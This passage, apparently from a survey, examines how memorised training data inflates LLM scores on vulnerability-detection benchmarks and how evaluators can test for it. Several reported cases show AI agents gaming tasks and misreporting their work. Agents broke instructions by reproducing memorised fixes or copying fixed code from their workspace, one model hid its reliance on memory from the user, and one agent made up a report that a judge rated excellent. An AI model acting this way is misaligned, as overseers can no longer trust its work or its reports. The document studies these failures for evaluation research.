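The question also gives the model the CVE number, whereas a detection test shows it code without the number. A more relevant test would show the old `process` method and ask which project it came from and which CVE describes it. A correct answer would show that the model recognised the case, but not that its verdict depended on recognising it. Evaluators would have to check the CVE number, since models can invent them, as Qwen3-4B did.

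### Searching open training data

When the training data is public, researchers can search it. *LessLeak-Bench* describes the most extensive search of this kind for software benchmarks. The researchers split each benchmark sample and each StarCoder training file into pairs of neighbouring tokens, then looked for cases where the two sets of pairs, A and B, had a high Jaccard similarity:

J = number of pairs in both A and B ÷ number of pairs in A or B

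They used a fast approximate method instead of calculating similarity for all 1.7 trillion combinations, and flagged matches that scored above 0.7. Eight people checked the matches and confirmed fewer than 30% as real duplicates. On average, 4.8% of the samples in Python benchmarks had leaked, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++.

The low figure for C and C++ is reassuring, but the method probably misses many leaks of single functions. If a function with 100 distinct token pairs appears unchanged in a file with 2,000, the similarity is only 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%, far below the threshold. A search for functions inside files would be a better test for a dataset like PrimeVul.

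The vulnerable and fixed versions of a function are often nearly identical, so a search of the training data that tolerates small differences may match the vulnerable function to a file containing only the fixed one. A search for copied code will also miss any advisory that describes the flaw only in English.

StarCoder-7B solved programming exercises confirmed as leaked from the APPS benchmark 4.9 times as often as the rest of the benchmark. How much this raised its overall score depends on the share of exercises that leaked, and the paper's figures for that share conflict. It gives 10.8%, which would raise the score by about 42%, but it also lists 108 leaked exercises out of 10,000, which is about 1.1% and would raise the score by about 4%.

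### Measuring how familiar a text looks

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data without access to that data. Most methods use the model's next-token probabilities to calculate its loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the text and is often unusually low for text it was trained on. But some texts, such as a standard loop or a licence notice, are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. Zlib, one of the oldest methods, corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size.

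In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For each type of text, they matched samples from the training data with samples from outside it that were similar in vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone. It did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.50.

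The best membership inference methods reached an AUC of only 0.68, meaning they scored a text from the training data above a text from outside it about two times in three. That is far too unreliable for deciding whether a particular function was in a model's training data. Zlib was one of the best methods, but it averaged only 0.59 on text from pre-training, where most public code and advisories would appear. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion.

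The scores became misleading when the two groups of text differed in other ways. In a test without the careful matching, the AUROC of some methods changed by up to 0.42. An evaluator who compared CVEs from 2015 with CVEs from 2026 could easily make this mistake, because the code and the style of the descriptions changed between those years. Many commercial models also don't give outsiders the probabilities that these methods need.

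### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

A model that has memorised an answer may not need to work it out. Lan and colleagues use this to test for contamination. They make a model answer maths questions without writing any reasoning, using both the original questions and new versions that have different numbers and wording but need the same steps. If the model does much better on the originals, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

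When the model is allowed to reason, the difference shrinks because the model can solve the new questions too. Testing a reasoning model in the usual way can therefore hide memorisation. The new versions are essential because a strong model may solve some questions immediately without having seen them before.

Adapting this to vulnerabilities would be difficult. Changing the numbers in a maths problem usually leaves it about as hard, but rewriting a function can make its flaw easier or harder to see. A model might also recognise a common pattern such as Zip Slip without having memorised the case. Because there are only two possible answers, a change in response bias could also look like memorisation. If the test contained only vulnerable code, a model that labelled rewritten functions vulnerable slightly less often would appear to have memorised the originals. A fair test would also need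 safe functions rewritten in the same way.

### How later training hides contamination

Tests of this kind may also fail because of how developers train modern models. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with questions from six maths and science tests and worked answers from a stronger model. They then ran ten contamination detectors on the models before and after reinforcement learning.

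Before reinforcement learning, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.89 on the Qwen model, and several simpler ones reached about 0.73. Most detectors got worse as the model received more reinforcement learning. Many rely on a model being more confident about material it has trained on. Reinforcement learning made the model more confident in general, and the gap in confidence between seen and unseen questions narrowed.

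The benefit of the leak shrank too, but it didn't disappear. The table shows average scores on the six tests, where both versions of each model received reinforcement learning on clean data:

| | Clean model | Contaminated model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before reinforcement learning | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 40.5% | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 33.3% | 40.7% | 7.4 points |
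| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 35.4% | 41.7% | 6.3 points |

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and trained them on the leaked questions and worked answers in the final stage of training. Most detectors then did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident about similar questions they had not been trained on, so confidence no longer distinguished the leaked questions from the others.

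This study did not cover vulnerability detection. But the leading models all go through extensive reinforcement learning, so when one of these contamination detectors finds no sign of a benchmark, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it.

### Agents that answer from memory

The clearest signs of memorisation come from coding agents, models that can read files, edit code and run programs. These agents write or repair code rather than detect flaws, but a patch contains much more detail than a one-word verdict, so copying is easier to see.

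Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, audited 17 combinations of model and agent program. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The audit used a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built from public security fixes in Python projects. In each of its 186 tasks, an agent has to write a feature that a human developer once wrote with a vulnerability in it. Zhao and colleagues based the tasks on code from before the fix so that the prompt wouldn't reveal it, but they couldn't keep the fix out of the models' training data.

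Agents were instructed to work out their own solutions and not to recover an existing fix. Endor Labs confirmed 182 violations and attributed 137 of them to memory of the training data. In six others, the agent found a fixed copy of the code in its workspace. Most of the evidence for memorisation is specific text that agents reproduced, such as comments hundreds of characters long, typing errors from the original patch, and CVE numbers that weren't in the prompt. Two programmers are very unlikely to write the same long comment independently, although they may well write the same bounds check.

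If every combination attempted all 186 tasks, the audit confirmed memorisation in about 4% of attempts. The real share could be higher, since an agent can use a memorised fix without copying its comments. Removing the violations and correcting scoring errors lowered the share of secure solutions for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. Some other combinations improved, so the corrections also affected the scores, and memorisation doesn't account for the whole drop. Endor Labs classified the cases itself, and Compagna mentions no outside review.

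Academic researchers found something similar in a different benchmark. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave models 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to fix, without web access. They compared each patch with the developer's own, using a score from 0 to 1:

similarity = 0.3 × matching tokens + 0.3 × matching tokens with extra weight on keywords + 0.2 × matching code structure + 0.2 × matching data flow

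A patch counted as memorised if it scored above 0.75. In one set-up, the model received only the vulnerable code and the code immediately around it. In the other, it worked as an agent with the whole repository, a crash report and an input that triggered the flaw.

| Model | Patches above 0.75, model alone | Patches above 0.75, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
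| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps agents reproduce memorised fixes, but it could equally help them work out the right fix themselves. Many memory errors have one obvious repair, such as a bounds check in a particular place, and an agent that can run the program is more likely to find it. The paper's example is a patch that adds the same check as the developer's but has a different error message and comment. This is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a copied comment, so the 22% to 28% is better read as a rate of close matches than of memorisation.

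Another of their results suggests that agents often don't need the memorised fix. They built a benchmark by moving old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewriting the surrounding code so that the original patch would no longer work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the agent program Codex, still stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks, compared with 97.3% on the unmodified benchmark. The two sets contain different flaws, and stopping one crash is a weak test. Only 59.2% of the model's patches passed the stricter checks. Even so, if agents had depended heavily on memorised patches, the 97.2% figure would probably have been lower.

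Agents sometimes mention that they know a project's code, but usually not in their messages to the user. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering, or trying to remember, the original code in 64% of its written reasoning and in none of its messages to the user. The 64% includes failed attempts to remember, and the researchers didn't check whether the remembered code was right. They couldn't read the reasoning of the other four models, whose messages almost never mentioned remembering the code.

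Knowing a project didn't reliably keep agents from repeating its old mistakes. The researchers prepared two versions of each project, in which similar code elsewhere was either secure or insecure. In the secure version, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions built successfully and avoided the known flaw, compared with 42% in the insecure version. The average drop across all five models was 35 percentage points, so the code the agents were given had a large effect on what they wrote, whatever they remembered of the original.

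## Testing on code the model has not seen

Researchers can test models on cases they can't have memorised and compare the results with scores on older public ones. The two main ways to do this are to split public vulnerabilities by date, treating those disclosed after a model's training cutoff as unseen, and to use private code that has never left the company that wrote it.

Vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training cutoff are often in code that was public before it. Heartbleed's faulty code was public for two years before anyone reported the flaw, so a model trained in that period could have seen the code but not the report. If the test uses private code, the model should have seen neither. In both kinds of test, a model that relies on memorised cases should do worse on unseen ones, but so should any model if the unseen cases are harder.

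### A public benchmark and a private product

Dozono and colleagues presented the most direct comparison of public and private code at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025. They used 100 public vulnerabilities from CWE-Bench-Java, each from a different open-source project, and 35 private ones from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with over 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale's maker, CQSE, had recorded the private vulnerabilities in its internal issue tracker and never published them as CVEs.

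For each case, the model received the unpatched version of every file that the fix changed. It had to list the vulnerabilities it found and the methods involved in each. A reported vulnerability counted as correct if it included a method that the fix changed, and as a false alarm otherwise. The five models were leading ones at the time, but newer models have since overtaken them all.

| Model | Precision, public → private | Recall, public → private | F1 score, public → private |
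|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% → 22% | 75% → 40% | 57% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% → 26% | 74% → 57% | 51% → 35% |
| GPT-4o | 67% → 45% | 76% → 57% | 71% → 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% → 43% | 42% → 26% | 51% → 32% |
| o3-mini | 62% → 36% | 68% → 46% | 65% → 40% |
| Average | 56% → 34% | 67% → 45% | 59% → 37% |

Every model did worse on the private code by every measure. The drop in precision was statistically significant for all except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five were tested on the same 35 cases. If those cases are unusually hard, all five scores will be lower.

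### Other reasons for the private gap

Dozono and colleagues sorted the flaws in both sets into two broad classes, access control and injection. Access control made up 46% of the public cases but 71% of the private ones. This difference can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o found 85% of the public access-control flaws and only 69% of the public injection flaws. If the public set had had the private set's proportions, GPT-4o's recall on it would have risen from 76% to about 80%.

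A bigger problem is that the same class may cover different kinds of flaw in the two sets. All 46 public "access control" cases are path traversal flaws, such as Zip Slip. The private cases had no CWE types, and some may be quite different flaws, such as missing permission checks, which are harder to find from the code alone. GPT-4o's F1 score for access control fell from 80% on the public cases to 45% on the private ones. For injection flaws, where the two sets are probably more alike, its score rose slightly, from 63% to 67%. But there were only 10 private injection cases, and the other four models did worse on them than on the public ones.

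Teamscale may also be an unusual product. One team wrote it in a fairly consistent style, and its internal libraries may be unfamiliar even to models that analyse code well. CQSE uses code review and automatic security checks, which may have caught the easier flaws before they reached the issue tracker. The scoring would also lower recall if CQSE's fixes tended to be smaller, because a fix that changes ten methods gives the model ten chances to name a correct one.

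The study did not run an ordinary static analyser, a program that checks code against fixed rules, as a control. Such a program has no training data to memorise, so a similar fall of about 20 points in its recall would probably have meant that the private cases were just harder. The results are good evidence that a score on public Java code may not carry over to a company's own product, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from memorisation.

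Dozono and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison of how well models complete and summarise public and private code. The models did significantly worse on private C++ code but not on private C# code, so a performance gap between public and private code isn't inevitable.

### The same benchmark split by date

Dozono and colleagues also split the 100 public cases by the year of the CVE record. This split avoids comparing many projects with a single product, but the newer group is very small.

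| Model | Stated training cutoff | Recall, 81 CVEs before 2023 | Recall, 19 CVEs from 2023 on | Change in F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 80% | 58% | −18 points |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 73% | 47% | −26 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 42% | 42% | −5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 78% | 63% | −11 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 75% | 68% | −5 points |

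Only GPT-4o and o3-mini had any statistically significant drops, and Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

The split between older and newer CVEs doesn't match the models' training cutoffs either. Of the 19 newer CVEs, 18 date from 2023, so both Claude models could have seen the advisories for all 18. Even GPT-4o and o3-mini could have seen any published before October. These two models have the earliest cutoffs and had the largest drops in recall, as memorisation would predict, but both come from OpenAI and may share much of their training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's cutoff is only a month later, and its recall didn't change.

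### How uncertain GPT-4o's gap is

GPT-4o's recall was 0.80 on the older cases and 0.58 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.22. With so few cases, chance could account for much of it. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with other cases of the same kind. For two recall values r₁ and r₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ cases, it is

standard error = √(r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n₂)

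Here that gives

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 81 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 19) = √(0.0020 + 0.0128) ≈ 0.12

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap:

0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.12 ≈ −0.02 to 0.46

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight advantage on newer cases to a 46-point drop. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 19 newer cases. If GPT-4o had found two more of them, the gap would have been 12 points instead of 22.

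The interval includes zero, yet Dozono and colleagues report a significant result for the same gap, with p = 0.0416. If recall were the same in both groups, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The two methods give slightly different results because the significance test assumes that both groups share one recall, 76%. That assumption gives a standard error of about 0.11 and puts the p-value just below the usual 5% threshold. The result is borderline by either method. The researchers also ran 15 such tests on the date split, so about one might well fall below 5% by chance.

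The same formula gives an interval of about 0 to 37 points for the difference between GPT-4o's recall on public and private code. Researchers would need far more cases to detect small effects. For example, if recall fell from 80% to 70%, each group would need more than 140 cases for the interval to exclude zero.

### Why recent cases may differ

Newer vulnerabilities can be harder to detect for reasons unrelated to training data. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The median vulnerable package had about 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 and 6,100 in 2026. Any model that struggles with large codebases would do worse on the 2026 cases, even if it had memorised nothing.

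A model can also score higher on the newer code. Zibaeirad and Vieira gave GPT-4.1-mini vulnerable code from CWE-Trace and asked it to rank the possible weakness types. Its ranking score rose from 5.8% on samples from before 2025 to 27.6% on those from 2025. They attribute much of the increase to the shorter list of types, which falls from 74 in the older group to 19 in the newer one. The newer samples also average 61 lines, compared with 109 for the older ones.

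A recent CVE may also resemble an old one. The second path traversal flaw in zt-zip became public in November 2026, eight years after the first. A model that had memorised the first advisory could have a useful hint about the second flaw, even if its training cutoff was before November.

Dozono and colleagues suggest two more reasons a date split might hide memorisation. The vulnerable code may have been in the training data long before its CVE, which could make the project easier for a model to understand. Programmers have also used AI assistants more since 2022, so newer code may resemble what models write and be more familiar to them.

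A model's training cutoff may be uncertain. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* tests models on dated events and looks for sudden drops in accuracy. It finds that models often have several partial cutoffs, and that the dates developers state can be wrong by months or years. Evaluators should therefore leave a margin after the stated cutoff, since the model may already have seen a flaw disclosed a week later.

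### Comparing models with different cutoffs

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) improves on a single date for all models by applying each model's own training cutoff. The dataset contains about 30,600 Java methods from 1,740 CVEs and their projects. For the cutoff test, Szolnoki and Antal used a sample of 200 methods from CVEs published since July 2023.

| Model | Training cutoff | F1 score, all 200 methods | F1 score, only CVEs after the cutoff |
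|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 44.4% | 48.0% |

The paper states that the four strongest models all did better on the newer CVEs, but its table shows DeepSeek-V3 doing slightly worse. The improvement in the other three is still the opposite of what one would expect if memorised cases were raising the scores a lot. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older cases may be harder. The sample is also small, with only about 35 vulnerable methods if they make up the same proportion as in the whole dataset. The share of vulnerable code may also differ between older and newer cases, which would change the F1 score.

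This kind of dataset could support a better test, in which two models judge the same cases but only one could have seen the answers. In the full test set, 5,678 methods come from CVEs published after GPT-4o's cutoff but before Claude Sonnet 4's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o's recall fell from 60% on cases before both cutoffs to 45% on cases between them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70% to 65%. Harder cases would lower both models' recall, so GPT-4o's extra loss of 10 points would be a rough estimate of how much access to the answers helped Claude. It would be rough because a stronger model may also cope better with harder cases.

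### When there is no gap

A model may score the same on old and new code because it has memorised nothing, or because it is too weak for the test to reveal memorisation. The second case is called a floor effect. On a test with equal amounts of vulnerable and patched code, a model that calls everything safe scores 50% on both old and new cases. Even if it had memorised a third of the old advisories, its score would be the same, because its answers don't depend on the code. The models tested on CWE-Trace scored near chance on cases from both before and after 2025, so memorisation didn't raise their scores much. They may still have memorised some defects, and memorisation could still inflate a stronger model's score.

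A gap between scores on seen and unseen code is also hard to detect when a model finds nearly all new flaws, because memorised cases can add little to its score. This may soon be a problem for easy benchmarks, since the best models keep improving.

The form of the question also affects whether accuracy falls after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of questions from the same dated maths and physics papers. For the first kind, models filled in words missing from a paper's summary, and accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, dropped from 45.1% to 41.5%. For the second, models had to solve multi-step problems that o4-mini had written from the papers' theorems, and accuracy averaged over eight models was about 2 points higher after the cutoff.

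They then had o4-mini reword programming problems from a set on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse when the problems were published after their training cutoffs. The required solutions stayed the same, but the clear drop disappeared. A model that shows no gap may therefore still have been trained on the test cases. However, the wording of the test may have made the memorised text less useful, in which case the score may not be inflated either. None of these tests involved vulnerabilities. Vulnerability detection tests usually show the original code unchanged, which makes it easier to recognise, but the model must give a judgement that may be worded quite differently in the training data.

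### Test sets that keep renewing

A good score on new cases is useful evidence even without an older set for comparison. N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, is designed to test models on such cases. According to mufeedvh, in *N-Day-Bench*, it takes them from GitHub's security advisories every month and gives the model each repository as it was just before the fix. One AI agent writes an answer key from the advisory. The model being tested then receives some hints and has 24 steps to explore the code and report the flaw. Another agent judges the report.

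The technology site AI Beat describes the run of 13 April 2026, which kept 47 of the 1,000 advisories considered. All the vulnerabilities became public after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, GLM-5.1 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 80.0, Kimi K2.5 77.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.5. Newer models have since overtaken several of these models. If the scores were simple percentages of cases solved, a score of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the run can't reliably rank the top four.

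Memorised advisories can't easily explain these results, which suggest that good models could find many newly disclosed flaws when given some hints. But the benchmark didn't include safe code, so it doesn't show how often the models raise false alarms. The judging may also be unreliable. A commenter on Hacker News described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 never found the vulnerable file, ran out of steps and made up a report, which the judge rated "excellent".

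*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a model's training cutoff from the user and collects memory-related flaws published after that date from six public sources. It can also add safe code in a chosen proportion to measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues used it to test ten models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, both now old. Two models with different cutoffs may get different tests, so their scores are comparable only if the evaluator uses the later cutoff for both.

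A benchmark that adds new cases may still contain old ones. The x.js collection runs to mid-2026 but also includes two older datasets, whose newest CVEs date from 2022. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can keep adding newly disclosed flaws in browsers and Linux, but it also draws on Mozilla advisories going back to 2018. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, solved 58% of the benchmark's 344 cases, but the task was to write an input that triggers a flaw, based on specific instructions, rather than to decide whether unfamiliar code is vulnerable. *RealVuln* (2026) acknowledges that models have probably seen some or all of its 26 Python repositories, and describes plans to add ones published after the models' training cutoffs.

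Adding new cases to a test also takes work, which affects the choice of cases. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, used AI agents to turn CVE records into working repair tasks. This took an average of 48 minutes per CVE, compared with 5 to 24 hours for experts. They favoured CVEs with public patches or attack code and excluded those that needed special hardware or commercial software. Results on such a test are weak evidence of how a model handles the flaws it leaves out. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) describes a repair benchmark that collects new Linux bugs every week, but only ones that an automated testing program has found.

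### Planting new flaws

Evaluators can also create new flaws by taking working code, removing a check or introducing some other mistake, and recording what they changed. No advisory describes these flaws, and evaluators can choose the type and difficulty of each one instead of waiting for someone to disclose a flaw.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a language model plants common types of flaws in code from GitHub. The planted code may differ in style from the code around it, so a detector could detect the edit without recognising the flaw. A good control would be harmless edits made elsewhere by the same model. If the detector reports those too, it is probably reacting to the style. The original code may also contain real flaws that nobody has found, and the benchmark counts a correct report of one as a false alarm.

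Planting flaws in public code doesn't fully prevent memorisation from affecting the results. A model that has memorised the original function might detect a missing check because the altered code differs from the original. Testing on private or very recent code avoids this.

Some tests start from real CVEs. Lee and colleagues list ZeroDayBench among the benchmarks that use real vulnerabilities and have to be built by hand. If evaluators move a known flaw to a different project, the model can't just repeat the advisory, but it may still recognise the mistake. The test is therefore a good measure of whether knowledge of one flaw transfers to another program, but a weaker measure of whether the model can find an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

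### What retraining does to a dated test

A test set that is new to one model may be in its successor's training data. For example, a vulnerability made public in March 2026 is unseen for a model with a January cutoff, but a model with a June cutoff may have memorised it, which would give that model an advantage on the same test.

Removing the advisories from the training data wouldn't fully solve the memorisation problem, because the fixed code stays in the project. *BenchChecker* (2026) finds that more than half of the patches in six bug-fixing benchmarks are still present in the current versions of the repositories. Model developers usually train on recent copies of popular repositories, so a new model may see the same fix many times.

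To illustrate the problem, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark from 2024 on which an agent trained in 2026 scores much higher because it has memorised published fixes. In practice, the agent would probably also be better at analysing code, and its score wouldn't show how much of the gain came from each. It might also have been trained on similar tasks. Luo and colleagues used their system to create a test and over 1,000 training tasks, and training on those tasks raised Qwen3-32B's score on the test from 5.3% to 35.8%.

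*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends updating benchmarks regularly, as statisticians update the goods in a consumer price index. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable because the cases differ, so evaluators can run an unchanged older model on every new version. If the older model's score falls by 10 points, the new cases are probably harder, and a newer model whose score stays the same has probably improved.

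Private tests can also leak, and they remain useful only as long as everyone who receives them keeps them private. Dozono and colleagues share the Teamscale cases only with individual research groups, partly to keep them out of future training data. But they had to send the code to the companies whose models they tested, which they did under CQSE's contracts with those companies.

### Choosing a design

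The best design depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Most suitable test |
|---|---|
| Will the model work on our own software? | Past vulnerabilities from that software that were never made public, mixed with safe code |
| Did access to published answers raise the score? | The same cases given to models with cutoffs before and after the disclosures |
| Can current models find flaws without having read about them? | Cases disclosed after the latest cutoff, with safe code to measure false alarms |
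| Which types of flaw does the model miss? | Planted flaws of each type in private or recent code, with harmless edits as a control |

A company choosing a security tool will often find the first test the easiest to set up, because its issue tracker may already record the defects the tool should find. The results apply only to that company's code, but that is the code it needs to protect.

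## Testing whether the verdict follows the flaw

Evaluators can also change a piece of code and see whether a model's verdict changes when it should. If they rename the variables in the unpatched heartbeat function behind Heartbleed, the flaw remains, so the verdict should stay "vulnerable". If they add the missing length check, the verdict should change to "safe". A model that traces the code should get both right, while one that relies on memory or a general pattern may not.

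### Scoring patched pairs

In a test with patched pairs, the model judges the same code before and after its security fix. It gets credit only if it calls the old version vulnerable and the new one safe. Answering "vulnerable" to everything therefore earns nothing, because that answer is wrong for one version in every pair. Three strategies that ignore the code would score as follows:

| Strategy | Accuracy | F1 score | Pairs right |
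|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A coin toss for each version | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A model that ignores the code and answers "vulnerable" with probability q gets, on average, q × (1 − q) of the pairs right. This is at most 25%, so a bias towards one answer can't inflate this score the way it can inflate an F1 score.

Separate accuracy figures for the vulnerable and patched versions give only a range for the pair score. If a model is right on a share a of the vulnerable versions and a share b of the patched ones, its pair score is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. The small DeepSeek-R1 model that Zibaeirad and Vieira tested was right on 96.1% of the vulnerable versions and 4.5% of the patched ones, so its pair score must have been between 0.6% and 4.5%.

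Newer models also have trouble with such pairs. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, gave four of them 64 pairs of functions with use-after-free flaws. The last two columns here follow from the study's figures for accuracy and false positives:

| Model | Accuracy | Called both versions vulnerable | Both verdicts right | Both verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
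| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 23% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 58% | 8% | 16% |

A coin toss would also get about 25% of the pairs right, but it would get both verdicts wrong just as often. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 got both wrong in only 4% to 5% of pairs. When they gave the two versions different verdicts, they were right about five times in six, so they did respond to the fixes. But they gave both versions the same verdict in roughly 70% of pairs. The functions may have lacked code that the models needed, and none of the four models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

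Telling a vulnerable function from its patched version is harder than telling it from an unrelated safe function, because the two versions share nearly all their superficial features. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models did well when the safe examples were ordinary functions but struggled on patched pairs. Models trained without written reasoning raised many false alarms on patched code.

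### Rewriting code without changing what it does

The opposite test keeps the flaw but changes other parts of the code. Evaluators rename variables, add blank lines, insert code that never runs or restructure a loop. The verdict should stay the same as long as the program behaves as before. However, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of defect detectors which found that many publicly shared rewrites of this kind alter the code's behaviour. In C, for example, the seemingly harmless change of a length from an unsigned to a signed number can let a negative length through a check.

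Some rewrites remove clues from the code, such as renaming zt-zip's `process` method to `f1`, and others add false ones, such as renaming it to `safe_unpack`. If a model changes its verdict after the neutral rename, it may have relied on a memorised case or on the original name. If it changes its verdict only after the misleading rename, it may just rely too much on names, and it could make the same mistake on code it has never seen.

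To separate memorisation from a general weakness for such changes, evaluators can compare famous code with code the model is unlikely to have seen:

extra drop = (famous code − famous code rewritten) − (new code − new code rewritten)

Each term is the model's score on that code. If rewriting makes both kinds of code equally hard to analyse, the extra drop is zero. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that fix Java bugs. Rewriting lowered their success most clearly on Defects4J, an old and widely used benchmark, and less on the newer GitBug-Java. Renaming identifiers hurt Claude 3.7 in particular. In three open models, the drop also tended to be larger for code the model could predict more easily, though these correlations were small to medium. This is decent evidence of memorisation in program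 repair. The tests of vulnerability detection below don't include such a comparison, so their results are harder to interpret.

### SecLLMHolmes

Ullah, Han and colleagues introduced SecLLMHolmes, an early test that later studies have reused, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (December 2023). They ran it on eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Code Llama. All eight are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

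The test has 228 cases. The researchers wrote 48 of them by hand, as 24 vulnerable programs and their fixed versions. Another 30 come from 15 real CVEs and their patches, and the other 150 are altered versions of the handwritten programs. The paper's first version, *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, lists 13 kinds of alteration. Seven are meant to be trivial, such as adding whitespace or using random names. Six are misleading, such as putting "non vulnerable" in a vulnerable function's name, or adding a call to a real safety function that doesn't remove the flaw.

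One PaLM 2 model correctly reported that a program could write past the end of a buffer, then called the same program safe after the researchers added whitespace. The misleading names had a much larger effect. With a plain prompt, giving vulnerable functions reassuring names turned 8 or 9 of 12 verdicts from right to wrong for each of the two PaLM 2 models and Code Llama 34B. It turned one verdict for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 wrongly flagged a safe use of `strcat`, a function with a reputation for being unsafe. When its prompt included worked examples, useless safety calls led it to the wrong answer in 5 of 9 cases. Overall, the researchers report that changed names or added library functions could produce wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

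The small effects are hard to separate from chance. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, GPT-4 was right about one unaltered program in 8 of 10 runs with one prompt and 2 of 10 with another. One changed verdict among 12 could therefore be ordinary variation, though 8 or 9 could not. A good control would be to rerun the unaltered code as many times as the altered code.

These changed verdicts also provide little evidence about memorisation. The researchers wrote the programs themselves, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them, although simple examples of a weakness tend to look alike. The results mostly show that the models relied on names and familiar functions.

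The 15 real CVEs dated from 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. Every model got several of them wrong, and the models often called patched versions vulnerable. When Safdar and colleagues reused these pairs in 2025, some of the newer models they tested may have been trained on the fixes.

### Similar changes on later models

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested the same six misleading changes on o3, Claude 4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 4, this time using real C and C++ functions from BigVul. Misleading function names and useless safety calls still misled these models, but alarming variable names mostly didn't. On average across four of the changes, accuracy on C code fell by 29% of its original value for Gemini, 22% for Llama 4, 17% for Claude 4 and Qwen3, and 6% for GPT-4o.

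Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4o already had low accuracy on the functions used for one of the changes, so its drop may have been small because it had few correct verdicts to lose. BigVul's many wrong labels also make the accuracy figures unreliable. Still, if a verdict changes because of a function's name, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the label.

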